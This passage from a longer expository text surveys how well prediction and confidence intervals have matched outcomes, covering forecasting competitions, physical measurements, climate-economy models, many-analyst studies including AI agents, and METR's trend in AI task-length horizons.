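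Hindsight also affected the two analyses differently. The forum's experts wrote the oil scenarios in 1980, so Draper didn't design them to fit the outcome, but he chose the weights and the noise level after the price was known. This makes the failure more informative, because he knew the price and was free to choose the noise level, yet he still presented a distribution that put the actual price below its 1% point.

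The shuttle investigation had drawn attention to temperature before any of the statisticians chose their models. Pratt noted that the data were revealing only if this focus on temperature was legitimate, and not the product of a search through many variables. There is good reason to think it was legitimate, because engineers and managers had discussed the effect of cold on the O-rings the night before the launch. But the disaster itself can't show which interval is better, because a joint failure is about as likely whether the 90% interval for the erosion probability is 0.5 to 1 or 0.33 to 1, when the mean is 0.88 in both.

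Draper remarked that the extrapolation was necessary only because nobody had done enough basic science. The night before the launch, there were apparently no adequate engineering studies of how the O-rings behaved between 31°F and 53°F. The managers would have learned more from tests in that range than from any reweighting of curves fitted to warmer flights.

Draper also proposed a way to reduce the role of hindsight in choosing weights. The analyst picks several past dates, forecasts from each using only what was known then, and adjusts the weights until the stated probabilities match the outcomes. Draper did not do this for the oil example. Benedikt Pötscher objected that the procedure would use the same data to set the weights and to make the forecast, and Draper agreed that it was circular.

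## Past intervals checked against what happened

Ehrenberg objected to Draper's focus on catastrophes. He also asked why statisticians wrote so much about scarce data when many forecasters have plenty, and why they didn't map the conditions under which a model is already known to hold. He thought this kind of mapping made science routinely predictable. Counting how many outcomes fall inside their intervals across a whole collection of forecasts answers the objection about catastrophes, because nobody chose the forecasts for having gone wrong. Most such counts have found fewer outcomes inside the intervals than the stated probability implies, but the shortfall varies a good deal and a few methods have avoided it.

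### The M-competitions

Much of the evidence comes from a series of contests organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The first, published in 1982, compared how well methods forecast the final values of 1,001 annual, quarterly and monthly series. Researchers later used the same series to test intervals. In *Confidence intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) found that, in the data used to fit the models, about the right share of observations fell outside the intervals, but that the share was much higher for the forecasts. This was true for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

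Hyndman reports a similar result on Hyndsight, from a paper he published with colleagues in 2002. They tested exponential smoothing methods, which give recent values more weight than older ones. The 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of the withheld outcomes.

The most detailed figures come from Gardner's *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (1988), which also used exponential smoothing. For each model and number of steps ahead, Gardner measured the standard deviation of the errors on past data and computed two 95% intervals from it. The usual one assumes normally distributed errors and extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast. The other uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of the probability lies more than k standard deviations from the mean. Setting 1/k² to 5% gives k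 = 4.47, so this interval is 2.3 times as wide.

In a sample of 111 series, the usual intervals contained 79.1% of 1,528 outcomes, and the Chebyshev intervals contained 95.8%. Across all 1,001 series, the figures were 78.2% and 96.4%.

The 95% Chebyshev intervals came close to their intended coverage because two errors happened to cancel. The inequality is very cautious, so if the errors had followed a bell curve with the standard deviation that Gardner measured, only about 1 outcome in 130,000 would have fallen outside the intervals. About 1 in 24 did, because forecast errors were larger than the errors on the fitted data and didn't follow a bell curve. Gardner's 90% Chebyshev intervals, which extend 3.16 standard deviations each way, contained 90.8% of outcomes. A forecaster who wanted 95% coverage on these series therefore needed intervals between 1.6 and 2.3 times as wide as the usual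 ones. Gardner warned that the method might not work as well on other data.

Gardner's results by length of record are closer to the map Ehrenberg wanted. The table gives the coverage of both kinds of 95% interval on the 111 series.

| Observations used for fitting | Series | Usual interval | Chebyshev interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 17 | 57% | 83% |
| 20–29 | 6 | 80% | 95% |
| 30–39 | 16 | 81% | 96% |
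| 40–49 | 13 | 76% | 99% |
| 50–59 | 16 | 80% | 96% |
| 60 or more | 43 | 80% | 95% |

With very short records, even intervals more than twice the usual width contained too few outcomes. Above 20 observations, more data made almost no difference to the usual interval. But on the full collection, its coverage fell from 86% one step ahead to 74% eighteen steps ahead, a distance that only the monthly forecasts reached.

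### M4 and the newer models

The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series. It extended the earlier contests by evaluating prediction intervals as well as point forecasts (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*). Of the roughly 50 entrants, 18 supplied intervals for every series.

The scoring rule gave M4 contestants a reason to get the width right. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes the penalty for an interval as its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. Moving one end outwards by one unit therefore adds one point for width, but removes 40 points for distance if the outcome lies further out. A contestant who wanted the lowest expected penalty should widen the interval until the chance of an outcome beyond each end falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which leaves a 95% chance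 that the outcome falls inside.

The two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also had 95% intervals that contained the actual values about 95% of the time. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far-Reaching Contributions*, these were the first methods known to the organisers that hadn't considerably understated the uncertainty. Intervals for real series can therefore be calibrated, at least on average over a large collection.

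That average came from favourable conditions. Contestants could practise on a very large collection of series, and could withhold the last few values of each one to check their methods, as Castle and colleagues did. The series also covered different periods, so a single recession was unlikely to affect most of the forecasts at once. A forecaster who publishes intervals for one country's economy can't count on errors averaging out like this.

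Some newer forecasting systems generate thousands of possible future paths, from which the user can read off an interval. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, point out that these paths show how the future could vary if the fitted model is right. Generating more paths gives a more precise estimate of the model's own distribution, but doesn't reduce uncertainty about whether the model is right. An interval from a large neural network therefore has the same limitation as one that Gardner could have computed in 1988.

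These systems are also harder to test, because a model trained on a vast collection of data may already have seen the outcomes it is asked to forecast. That would make its coverage look better than it is. Chen and Wang therefore recommend using outcomes from after the training data ends, or documenting that the training and test data don't overlap. Their own comparison, on US-style macroeconomic variables such as inflation and interest rates, measured only point forecast errors. Ebrahim and colleagues found good coverage for TimesFM-3 in one simulated process, but this still needs to be tested on real series that the model hasn't seen.

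### Measurements of physical constants

Physicists also publish error bands, and later measurements can test them in the same way that outcomes test a forecast. Strictly, a band around a fixed constant is a confidence interval rather than a prediction interval, and the later, more precise value has to stand in for the true one.

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared 306 measurements of the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, taken from a 1975 compilation, with values from 1982. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, report that 7% of the later values fell outside the 98% intervals, compared with the 2% expected if the error bands had been right. People usually do much worse when asked for 98% ranges for uncertain quantities, with between 20% and 45% of the true values falling outside in typical experiments.

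The result depends on which measurements the analyst includes. Shlyakhter and Kammen used particle data up to 1990 and kept only cases where the new standard error was at most a quarter of the old one. In that sample, 16% of the values fell outside the 98% intervals.

The bell curve was least accurate for very large errors. In 1973, the physicist A. P. Bukhvostov compared 181 particle measurements from 1964 with much more precise values from 1972. The chance of an error larger than x standard deviations was roughly e⁻ˣ. For five standard deviations, that is about 0.7%, compared with 1 in 1.7 million for a bell curve.

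Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime became more accurate, but their error bands did not become better calibrated. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found that the stated error bands shrank along with the errors, and many results remained more than two standard errors from the value physicists later settled on.

Shlyakhter attributes the excess errors in these measurements largely to systematic error, such as a bias in one laboratory's readings. Although the measurements involved no choice between a linear and an exponential trend, this is still structural uncertainty in Draper's terms, as it was for the old error bands around the speed of light.

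### Population and energy projections

Shlyakhter applied the same check to two sets of official projections. In 1972, the United Nations published low, medium and high projections of each country's population in 1985. The 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions of the US government's *Annual Energy Outlook* each gave low and high projections for about 180 parts of the energy sector in 1990. Neither set came with a stated probability, so Shlyakhter assumed that the range from low to high was meant to contain 68% of outcomes. He would have measured more overconfidence if he had assumed a higher figure.

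He summarised each set of errors with a single number, u. In his model, the true standard deviation of an error is the stated one times a factor that varies from case to case but is never below one. The number u measures how far above one this factor tends to spread. If u is zero, the stated standard deviations are all correct and the errors follow a bell curve. As u grows, very large errors become far more common.

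Shlyakhter estimated that u was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for the population and energy projections. The table shows what his equations then imply for a 95% interval.

| u | Average ratio of true to stated standard deviation | Actual coverage of a 95% interval | Widening needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 95% | None |
| 1 | 1.8 | about 74% | 2 times |
| 3 | 3.4 | about 52% | 4 times |

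Shlyakhter proposed using past errors in this way to set default safety factors, like those engineers use. The analyst would compute the interval by the standard method, multiply its width by the factor for that type of forecast, and state the factor so that a reader could undo it. He acknowledged the main drawback, which is that a default factor ignores the quality of the particular study, so it widens a careful forecaster's intervals as much as a careless one's.

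The energy projections also show that projecting fewer years ahead doesn't guarantee better calibration. The 1987 projections for 1990 had somewhat smaller errors than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so the chance of an outcome far outside the range was about the same. Combining parts of the energy sector into larger totals didn't improve calibration either.

Shlyakhter and Kammen had earlier found less overconfidence, with u of about 1, in 69 projections of total US energy demand in 2000. They measured the spread from disagreement among forecasters, who included environmentalists, power companies and government agencies. Because they were writing in 1992, they used the average of eight projections from 1990 as the true value. They were therefore testing old projections against newer ones, which could share the same mistakes. Their result may not mean that disagreement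 between organisations is a better guide to uncertainty than one agency's low and high cases.

### Central banks

*Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, compared the typical size of the bank's past forecast errors with the typical size of a single statistical model's errors. The model predicts each economic variable from recent values of all the variables. Relative to the bank's past errors, the model understated uncertainty about unemployment and economic growth but overstated it about inflation. This comparison does not show how often outcomes fell inside prediction intervals.

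The paper's explanation is that the model and the forecasters had different information. The researchers fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2011, so its estimates reflected the downward trend in unemployment over that period, which the forecasters did not know about at the time. The forecasters did know that the government was about to introduce a goods and services tax, which would raise prices, but the model did not account for it. A model can overstate the forecasters' uncertainty if it is simpler than their methods, and understate it if its structure benefits from hindsight. Overall, the two sets of estimates were broadly similar.

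Past errors can also be a poor guide to future ones. In November 2007, the middle of the US Federal Reserve policymakers' projections for unemployment at the end of 2010 was 4.8%. The Fed published it with a typical error of 1.1 percentage points, based on the previous twenty years. Unemployment was actually 9.6%, so the miss was 4.4 times the typical error. If errors followed a bell curve with a constant spread, a miss this large would occur once in 80,000 forecasts.

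The 1.1 points came from a forecasting record rather than one model's formula, so the Fed's miss isn't an example of a single-model interval failing. *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* suggests that the spread of errors had changed or, more plausibly, that the errors don't follow a bell curve. The spread can also shrink. Many rich countries' economies became much steadier in the early 1980s, so a forecaster who based intervals on errors from the 1970s would probably have made them too wide for years afterwards.

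### How much of the shortfall is structural

These counts measure the combined effect of everything the intervals left out, not just a wrong model. Chatfield notes that not every possible cause applies in every case, and some of the figures help narrow them down.

Non-normal errors can't explain the whole shortfall in the M-competition series. For any distribution with a single peak, an interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean contains at least 88% of outcomes if the mean and standard deviation are right. For many fat-tailed distributions, the figure is close to 95%. Gardner's usual intervals contained only 79%, so unless the errors had more than one peak, many of the forecasts must have been biased or the standard deviations too small. Non-normality could still contribute indirectly, because the standard deviation will be underestimated if a short record contains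 none of the rare large errors.

Chatfield mentions the economist Clive Granger's proposal to publish 50% intervals, which are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions than 95% intervals. Narrower intervals avoid the problem of fat tails, but they still contain too few outcomes when the standard deviation is understated. If the real standard deviation is 1.5 times the stated one, a 50% interval contains only about 35% of outcomes.

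Uncertain parameters are also unlikely to be the main cause. Their effect should shrink as the record grows, yet coverage in Gardner's table stays near 80% from 20 observations to more than 60. The comparison is imperfect because the longer records were mostly monthly series, which he forecast further ahead.

Overfitting is harder to rule out. It would produce the pattern Makridakis and colleagues found, with good coverage on the fitted data and poor coverage on the forecasts. But a change in the series after the forecast date would also produce that pattern, as would a wrong model that happened to fit the past well.

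Mistakes in the data could account for much of the shortfall in some collections. Shlyakhter cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of routine scientific data are gross errors, such as copying mistakes. If every such error put a value outside its interval, the miss rate of an otherwise perfect 95% interval would rise to between 10% and 15%. He therefore dropped physical measurements that were more than ten standard deviations from the later value.

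Dropping extreme cases removes some of the structural error that an analyst might want to measure. In *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter left out 31 of the 164 countries because of extreme errors, with causes such as unexpected migration. He wrote that such cases could count as the use of a wrong model. He also left out 144 of the 544 energy projections because their errors were more than 100 times the stated uncertainty, which he considered too large for uncertain parameters to explain. Some of these projections may just have had almost identical low and high cases. His safety factors describe only the errors left after these exclusions, so they are too small to cover a badly wrong model.

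A wrong model and a changed world are the hardest causes to separate, because the distinction depends partly on the model. In one of the series Gardner examined, he fitted a model to the first 56 of 64 quarterly values, and the trend then changed sharply. Only three of the last eight values fell inside the usual 95% intervals, while all eight fell inside the Chebyshev intervals. The world changed if we assume the series had a stable trend, but if its trend could drift, a change of direction was part of its normal behaviour and the mistake was to use a model that didn't allow for it.

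The counts can put a rough ceiling on the structural share. If forecast errors followed a bell curve and the stated standard deviation was too small by the same factor in every series, the coverage of Gardner's usual intervals would imply that the real standard deviation was about 1.5 times the stated one. The coverage of his much wider 95% Chebyshev intervals would imply about 2.2 times. The stated intervals would then have left out between 55% and 80% of the total variance. Structural error probably contributed less than this on those series, because the figure also includes the other causes. The gap between 1.5 and 2.2 could mean that individual series had fat-tailed errors, or that the model suited some series much worse than others.

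A cleaner test would use the same series and forecast dates, and change only how the method treats structure. The analyst would compute one set of intervals from the best-fitting model and another from an average over several models, then count how many outcomes fall inside each set. David Madigan described a similar comparison in the discussion of Draper's paper. On most of the data sets he and his colleagues had analysed, model averaging predicted new data better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen. This suggests that uncertainty about structure matters on real data as well as in simulations. But better prediction can come from a more accurate central forecast or a more realistic spread, so Madigan's result doesn't show how much of the missing coverage averaging would restore.

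## Many models on one question: how large the structural share is

A direct way to study structural uncertainty is to give several models, or several research teams, the same question. This is more direct than counting how many outcomes fell inside past intervals, which can't separate a wrong model from the other causes of error. Each model or team gives a central answer and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The variance of the central answers is the between-structure variance, and the structural share is that variance divided by the total variance.

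Researchers don't have to wait for an outcome, so they can use this method for questions about the year 2100. But it measures how much the models disagree, which may be very different from how wrong they are.

The structural share also determines how much wider a typical single-model interval should be. If the share is s, the combined standard deviation is 1/√(1 − s) times the typical model's. The interval should be about 5% wider if the share is 10%, and twice as wide if it is 75%.

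### Six models of the climate and the economy

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compares six integrated assessment models, which link economic growth, emissions and warming. One, DICE, treats the world as a single economy and has 25 main equations. Another, IGSM, combines a model of many industries and regions with a full simulation of the Earth's climate.

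The researchers varied three parameters: population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Some of the models are too slow to run thousands of times, so they used a shortcut:

1. Each modelling team ran its model for a grid of parameter values centred on its own usual assumptions.
2. The researchers fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results. For temperature in 2100, the formulas explained more than 99.5% of the variation.
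3. They drew a million values of each parameter, using the same spread for every model, and put them through the formulas.

To check the shortcut, they also ran one full model, FUND, a million times. The shortcut's standard deviations were off by 1.2% on average, except for economic damages, where the error was 44%.

Gillingham and colleagues reported the standard deviation of the models' average results as a fraction of the total standard deviation. The table lists the square of this fraction, which is the share of total variance due to differences between the models' averages, and how much wider a typical model's interval would need to be.

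| Quantity | Share of variance between models | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output in 2100 | 2% | 1% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| Temperature in 2100 | 7% | 4% |
| Population in 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Emissions in 2100 | 14% | 8% |
| Damages in 2100 (three models) | 20% | 12% |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 (three models) | 64% | 67% |

For everything except the social cost of carbon, the three parameters mattered more than the choice of model. A temperature forecast from one typical model that properly allowed for uncertainty in the parameters would have had an interval of nearly the right width for the group. An interval based only on the disagreement between models would have been much too narrow, because the standard deviation of the models' average temperatures was 0.26°C, while the total standard deviation was 0.95°C. The reference interval for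 the 1986 oil price had the same weakness, because it reflected only the spread between models.

The 7% for temperature understates how much the choice of model can matter. The 90% interval for warming by 2100 is 2.3°C to 5.9°C in DICE and 2.6°C to 5.0°C in WITCH, another of the models. The chance of more than 5.0°C is therefore 5% in WITCH, but it is roughly 11% when the six models are weighted equally. One reason is that a one-degree change in climate sensitivity affects temperature in 2100 two and a half times as much in some models as in others. The variance formula averages the models' own variances, so differences in how strongly they respond to climate sensitivity don't count as between-structure variance.

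The structural share also depends on how much uncertainty the analyst gives the parameters. If Gillingham and colleagues had halved the spread of all three parameters, the same models' share of the temperature variance would have risen from 7% to nearly a quarter. Productivity growth has the largest effect on most of the results, because small differences in annual growth compound over a century. Gillingham and colleagues described it as the least carefully studied of the three.

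The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the future harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2005 dollars, its 90% interval was about $5 to $51 in DICE, $9 to $24 in WITCH and $0.40 to $7 in FUND. The WITCH and FUND intervals don't overlap. Gillingham and colleagues attribute FUND's low figures to how its damage function converts warming into loss. An analyst who had only FUND and varied population, productivity and climate sensitivity as much as the study did would almost never get a figure near the centre of WITCH's range.

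### The social cost of carbon across 147 studies

*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. With each study weighted equally, the estimates have a mean of $132 per ton and a median of $39, in 2020 dollars.

Most of the studies started from a simpler model and changed one or two parts of its structure. For example, warming might reduce each year's output in the simpler model but slow economic growth in the new version, so that the losses accumulate. Other studies added climate tipping points, or assumed that people can't fully replace lost nature with other goods. Some used distributional weights, which usually count a dollar lost by a poor person as worse than a dollar lost by a rich one. Several of these changes raised the estimate by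 around half, and distributional weights more than doubled it on average.

Moore and colleagues then measured which features explained the differences between estimates. Discounting, or how much less a future loss counts than a present one, accounted for 25% of the explained variance. The choice of model, together with how a study treated uncertainty about its model, made up 24%, and damage to economic growth made up 13%. The parameters for discounting and damages accounted for only 35% in total. Moore and colleagues attribute most of the rest to model structure and model uncertainty.

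The 35% isn't directly comparable with the shares from the six-model study. The analysis used the logarithms of the estimates, which reduces the influence of very high ones. It also removed differences between the studies' averages, and the 35% is a share of only the variance that the recorded features could explain.

Moore and colleagues suspected that the published estimates gave too little weight to the newer structures. They surveyed the studies' authors and received 48 complete responses. On average, these experts put the mean in the literature at $60 and the best estimate at $142. The experts attributed about two thirds of the gap to structural choices. Moore and colleagues also converted the responses into probabilities that a good model should include each of nine features. These probabilities averaged 58% to 69%, but the features appeared in only 2% to 23% of the literature.

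Finally, they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the published estimates. They used it to reweight the estimates towards the structures the experts preferred and towards lower discount rates from an earlier survey. The resulting distribution had a mean of $283, a median of $185 and a 5% to 95% range of $32 to $874.

This reweighting mostly moved the distribution upwards. The top of the new range is about 27 times the bottom, compared with about 100 times for the 90% range of the published estimates. The US government's 2021 interim estimates came from three older models, and their 75th percentile, $52, is the 10th percentile of the new distribution. Widening the government's interval by the same proportion in both directions would have left its centre far too low, judged by the new distribution.

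The $283 figure is sensitive to the method. When Moore and colleagues combined the experts' views with a regression instead of a random forest, the mean was $633. The experts had written the studies under review, so some were judging features they had helped introduce. The random forest also can't estimate the combined effect of features that no published model has combined.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

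In the abstract of their six-model study, Gillingham and colleagues conclude that parametric uncertainty matters more than structural uncertainty, while Moore and colleagues emphasise structure. Much of this conflict disappears when the two studies are compared on the same quantity. For the social cost of carbon, Gillingham and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for most of the variance. Their general conclusion rests on temperature, output and other quantities that depend less heavily on a damage function.

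The studies also differ in what they count as structure and what they count as parameters. Gillingham and colleagues varied climate sensitivity as a parameter but let each model keep its own discounting, so differences in discount rates counted as differences between models. Moore and colleagues treated discounting as a parameter but grouped climate sensitivity with the climate model's structure.

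The parametric share in Moore and colleagues' analysis depends heavily on how the categories are labelled, even when the data and statistical analysis stay the same. Their Earth system category accounts for 7% of the explained variance, and uncertainty about population and economic growth accounts for 5%. Counting both as parametric, along with discounting and damages, raises the parametric share from 35% to 47%. Counting only the kinds of parameter that Gillingham and colleagues varied lowers it to 12% at most.

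Some of this variance comes from ethical judgements rather than uncertainty about the world. Discount rates and distributional weights depend partly on such judgements about future generations and poorer people. If a government set these values as policy, its interval would narrow without anyone having learned more about the climate.

The way each study collected its models probably pushed the two results in opposite directions. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that their models' central projections were so similar partly because earlier comparisons had led modellers to revise them towards each other. Researchers in the 147 studies had a reason to make their models differ, since a paper that changes nothing is hard to publish. The true structural share for the social cost of carbon could therefore be higher than the six-model study implies or lower than the 147 studies imply.

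### Climate projections and the IPCC

Gillingham and colleagues criticise the common practice of measuring total uncertainty by the differences among models in a group, called an ensemble. They say the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has mostly taken this approach.

However, the IPCC has sometimes allowed for more uncertainty than its ensemble's spread shows. Its Fifth Assessment Report called the 5% to 95% range of the models' projections of global warming only "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. If the errors follow a bell curve and the probability is exactly 66%, the real standard deviation is about 1.7 times the ensemble's, and about two thirds of the variance comes from something other than the differences between the models. The adjustment was based on expert judgement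 rather than on how often earlier ensembles had missed.

By the time of the Sixth Assessment Report, some of the newest models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, which was hard to reconcile with other evidence. The IPCC therefore based its range for climate sensitivity on physical understanding, the warming observed since the nineteenth century and evidence about ancient climates. It judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C, and very likely (at least 90% probability) between 2°C and 5°C. It then used this assessment and the observed warming to constrain the models' temperature projections.

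The IPCC's fifth and sixth reports adjusted the models' ranges in opposite directions. The fifth gave the range a lower probability because the models might share errors or omit something, and the sixth gave less influence to models that warmed too quickly. In both cases, the IPCC needed evidence or judgement from outside the ensemble to interpret the ensemble's spread.

### Many research teams with the same data

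Analysts also make structural choices before they fit a model, such as how to measure a concept and which observations to exclude. Many-analyst studies measure the effect of these choices by giving independent teams the same data and question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites an early example in which 29 teams studied one soccer data set and disagreed about the size and statistical significance of an effect. In another, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

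The largest study in finance is *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 164 teams the records of 720 million trades in a European stock-index future from 2002 to 2018. Each team estimated the average yearly change in six features of the market, with a standard error for each estimate. Menkveld and colleagues call the variation between teams' estimates a "nonstandard error" and measure it by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They avoided the standard deviation because a few estimates were absurd, including one yearly change of 74,491%.

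The table compares the interquartile range of the teams' estimates with the range that the median standard error implies if errors follow a bell curve. Both are in percentage points a year.

| Yearly change in | Median estimate | Range between teams | Range implied by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1% | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Trading cost, all trades | 0.0% | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
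| Trading cost, clients' trades | 0.1% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Market orders' share of clients' orders | 0.0% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0% | 21.4 | 13.1 |

The variation between teams was about as large as the usual standard errors. It was larger for more abstract questions, such as market efficiency, which has no single accepted measure, than for questions such as clients' share of volume, which is fairly straightforward to calculate. If the variation between teams and the standard error are equal in size and independent, combining them would make a team's interval about 40% wider. That figure is probably too high, because some of the variation between teams comes from sampling noise that the standard errors already measure.

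These are confidence intervals for past trends, not prediction intervals, but forecasts that extended these trends would also disagree. For market efficiency, one important choice was the time scale. Comparing price movements over seconds and minutes tended to show a decline in efficiency, while some comparisons over days and months showed an increase. An analyst who used only one time scale would not have seen this difference in the standard error.

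Some of the variation reflected mistakes or poor work rather than reasonable disagreement. The interquartile range of the estimates was 25% smaller with a one-standard-deviation improvement in how well teams' code reproduced their results, and 33% smaller with the same improvement in reviewers' ratings of their papers. An interval that included all the variation between teams would therefore allow for some errors that a careful analyst could avoid.

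The range between teams' estimates fell by 47% over four stages, as the teams received reviewers' comments, read the five highest-rated papers and revised their estimates. But agreement after reading the same five papers may partly reflect imitation. Even with a cash reward for accuracy, the teams' average prediction of the standard deviation between teams was also 72% too low. Extreme answers inflated the actual standard deviation, but after Menkveld and colleagues removed the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates, most teams' predictions were still too low for five of the six questions.

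Giving teams a common method may not bring their estimates closer together. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy. With few restrictions, the interquartile range of their estimates was 3.1 percentage points. When the teams had to use the same research design, it rose slightly, to 4.0 points.

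AI systems have now made such studies much cheaper. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts working independently on three data sets often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported a hypothesis. Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about trading in a US stock fund. The interquartile range of the agents' estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the median standard error. For the human teams in the European study, the same ratio was between 0.8 and 2.7, but the data and most of the questions were different.

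Most of the disagreement about trading volume depended on whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Those that used dollars found it rose about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell about 5%. Both results can be correct, because a fund's share price can rise while fewer shares change hands. This disagreement came from an ambiguous question rather than uncertainty about the market. A forecaster who states exactly which quantity an interval refers to removes this part of the spread.

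### Models that borrow from each other

These comparisons treat the available models or analysts as if they represented the full range of possible ones. Even if they were a random sample, there would often be too few to estimate the structural share precisely. If the six climate-economy models were random draws from a normal distribution of possible models, the 95% confidence interval for their 7% share of the temperature variance would run from about 3% to 33%. With three models, the interval for the 64% share of the social cost of carbon would run from about a third to 99%.

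But the models share assumptions, so they are not independent draws. The six models all assumed a central climate sensitivity close to 3°C, and many modellers rely on the same estimates of long-run population growth. Most of the 147 studies of the social cost of carbon changed only one or two parts of an existing model. If a part they kept is wrong, their estimates can share the error.

Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 10, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.7. Of the variance of 100, 70 comes from error that all the models share and 30 from errors particular to each model. Only the particular errors make the models' predictions differ, so the standard deviation between models is about 5.5 rather than 10.

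With six such models, the variance of the average forecast's error is 70 + 30/6 = 75, so the standard deviation is 8.7. An analyst who assumed that the models were independent would divide 5.5 by the square root of six and report 2.2, about a quarter of the true figure. Adding more models of the same kind would widen the gap, because the stated error would approach zero while the real one could not fall below 8.4. Treating the 22 studies of climate sensitivity as independent measurements, as Nordhaus proposed, carries the same risk.

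The spread among AI analysts can depend heavily on which models they run on. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models, and all chose the same basic method, a regression on a time trend. None used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had used, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Gao and Xiao then repeated the first stage with 35 agents running on OpenAI's models, using the same data and the same ambiguous question. This time 34 of the 35 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points.

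Agreement between agents could also be misleading. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged, but showing the agents five highly rated reports reduced it by 80% to 99% among those that converged on the same kind of measure. For trading volume, most agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and most that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao concluded that the agents were mainly copying the examples.

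Researchers can also list the possible analysis choices and run every reasonable combination, instead of sampling analysts. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies, using one AI agent to list the choices, another to reject invalid ones and a third to run the analyses. In two of the studies, none of the remaining combinations gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. This approach doesn't depend on how popular each choice is, but near-duplicate combinations still count separately, as in Tukey's objection to model averaging. It also leaves out any choice the agents don't list.

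Researchers can look for errors that all temperature models share by comparing the models' results with observed warming and evidence about past climates. But the social cost of carbon can never be observed, so no one will be able to check whether the true value lies between $32 and $874. Any allowance for errors that the 147 studies share has to come from judgement, or from checking parts of the models, such as the damage function, against evidence.

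## Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress can find out within months that they were wrong, but they have only a few years of data, and they disagree about whether the main trend is exponential or faster.

### METR's trend in task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It describes how difficult a task an AI system can complete, not how long the system works. The researchers calculate it as follows:

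1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software tasks, and the researchers average the times of the successful attempts.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks several times each.
3. A logistic regression, the kind of S-shaped curve that Dalal and colleagues used for the O-rings, relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.
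4. The researchers plot the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which means a constant doubling time.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes in March 2025. In the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They got the interval by resampling the tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the trend line each time. The interval is parametric because every refit assumes a single exponential trend since 2019.

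They also extrapolated the trend to estimate when it would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They tested how sensitive this date was by varying the tasks, the AI systems, the human times and some technical settings. The resulting 80% interval was only about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. But it left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they said were "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

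The paper already contained signs that the trend might be changing. OpenAI's o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a line fitted only to systems from 2024 had a doubling time of 143 days. If the 2024–2025 trend continued, AI systems would probably reach the month-long horizon by the end of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven systems.

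### The forecast after 20 months

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI systems on new and harder tasks. A horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by then if it doubled every seven months, or to 32 hours if it doubled every four. The reported figure implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

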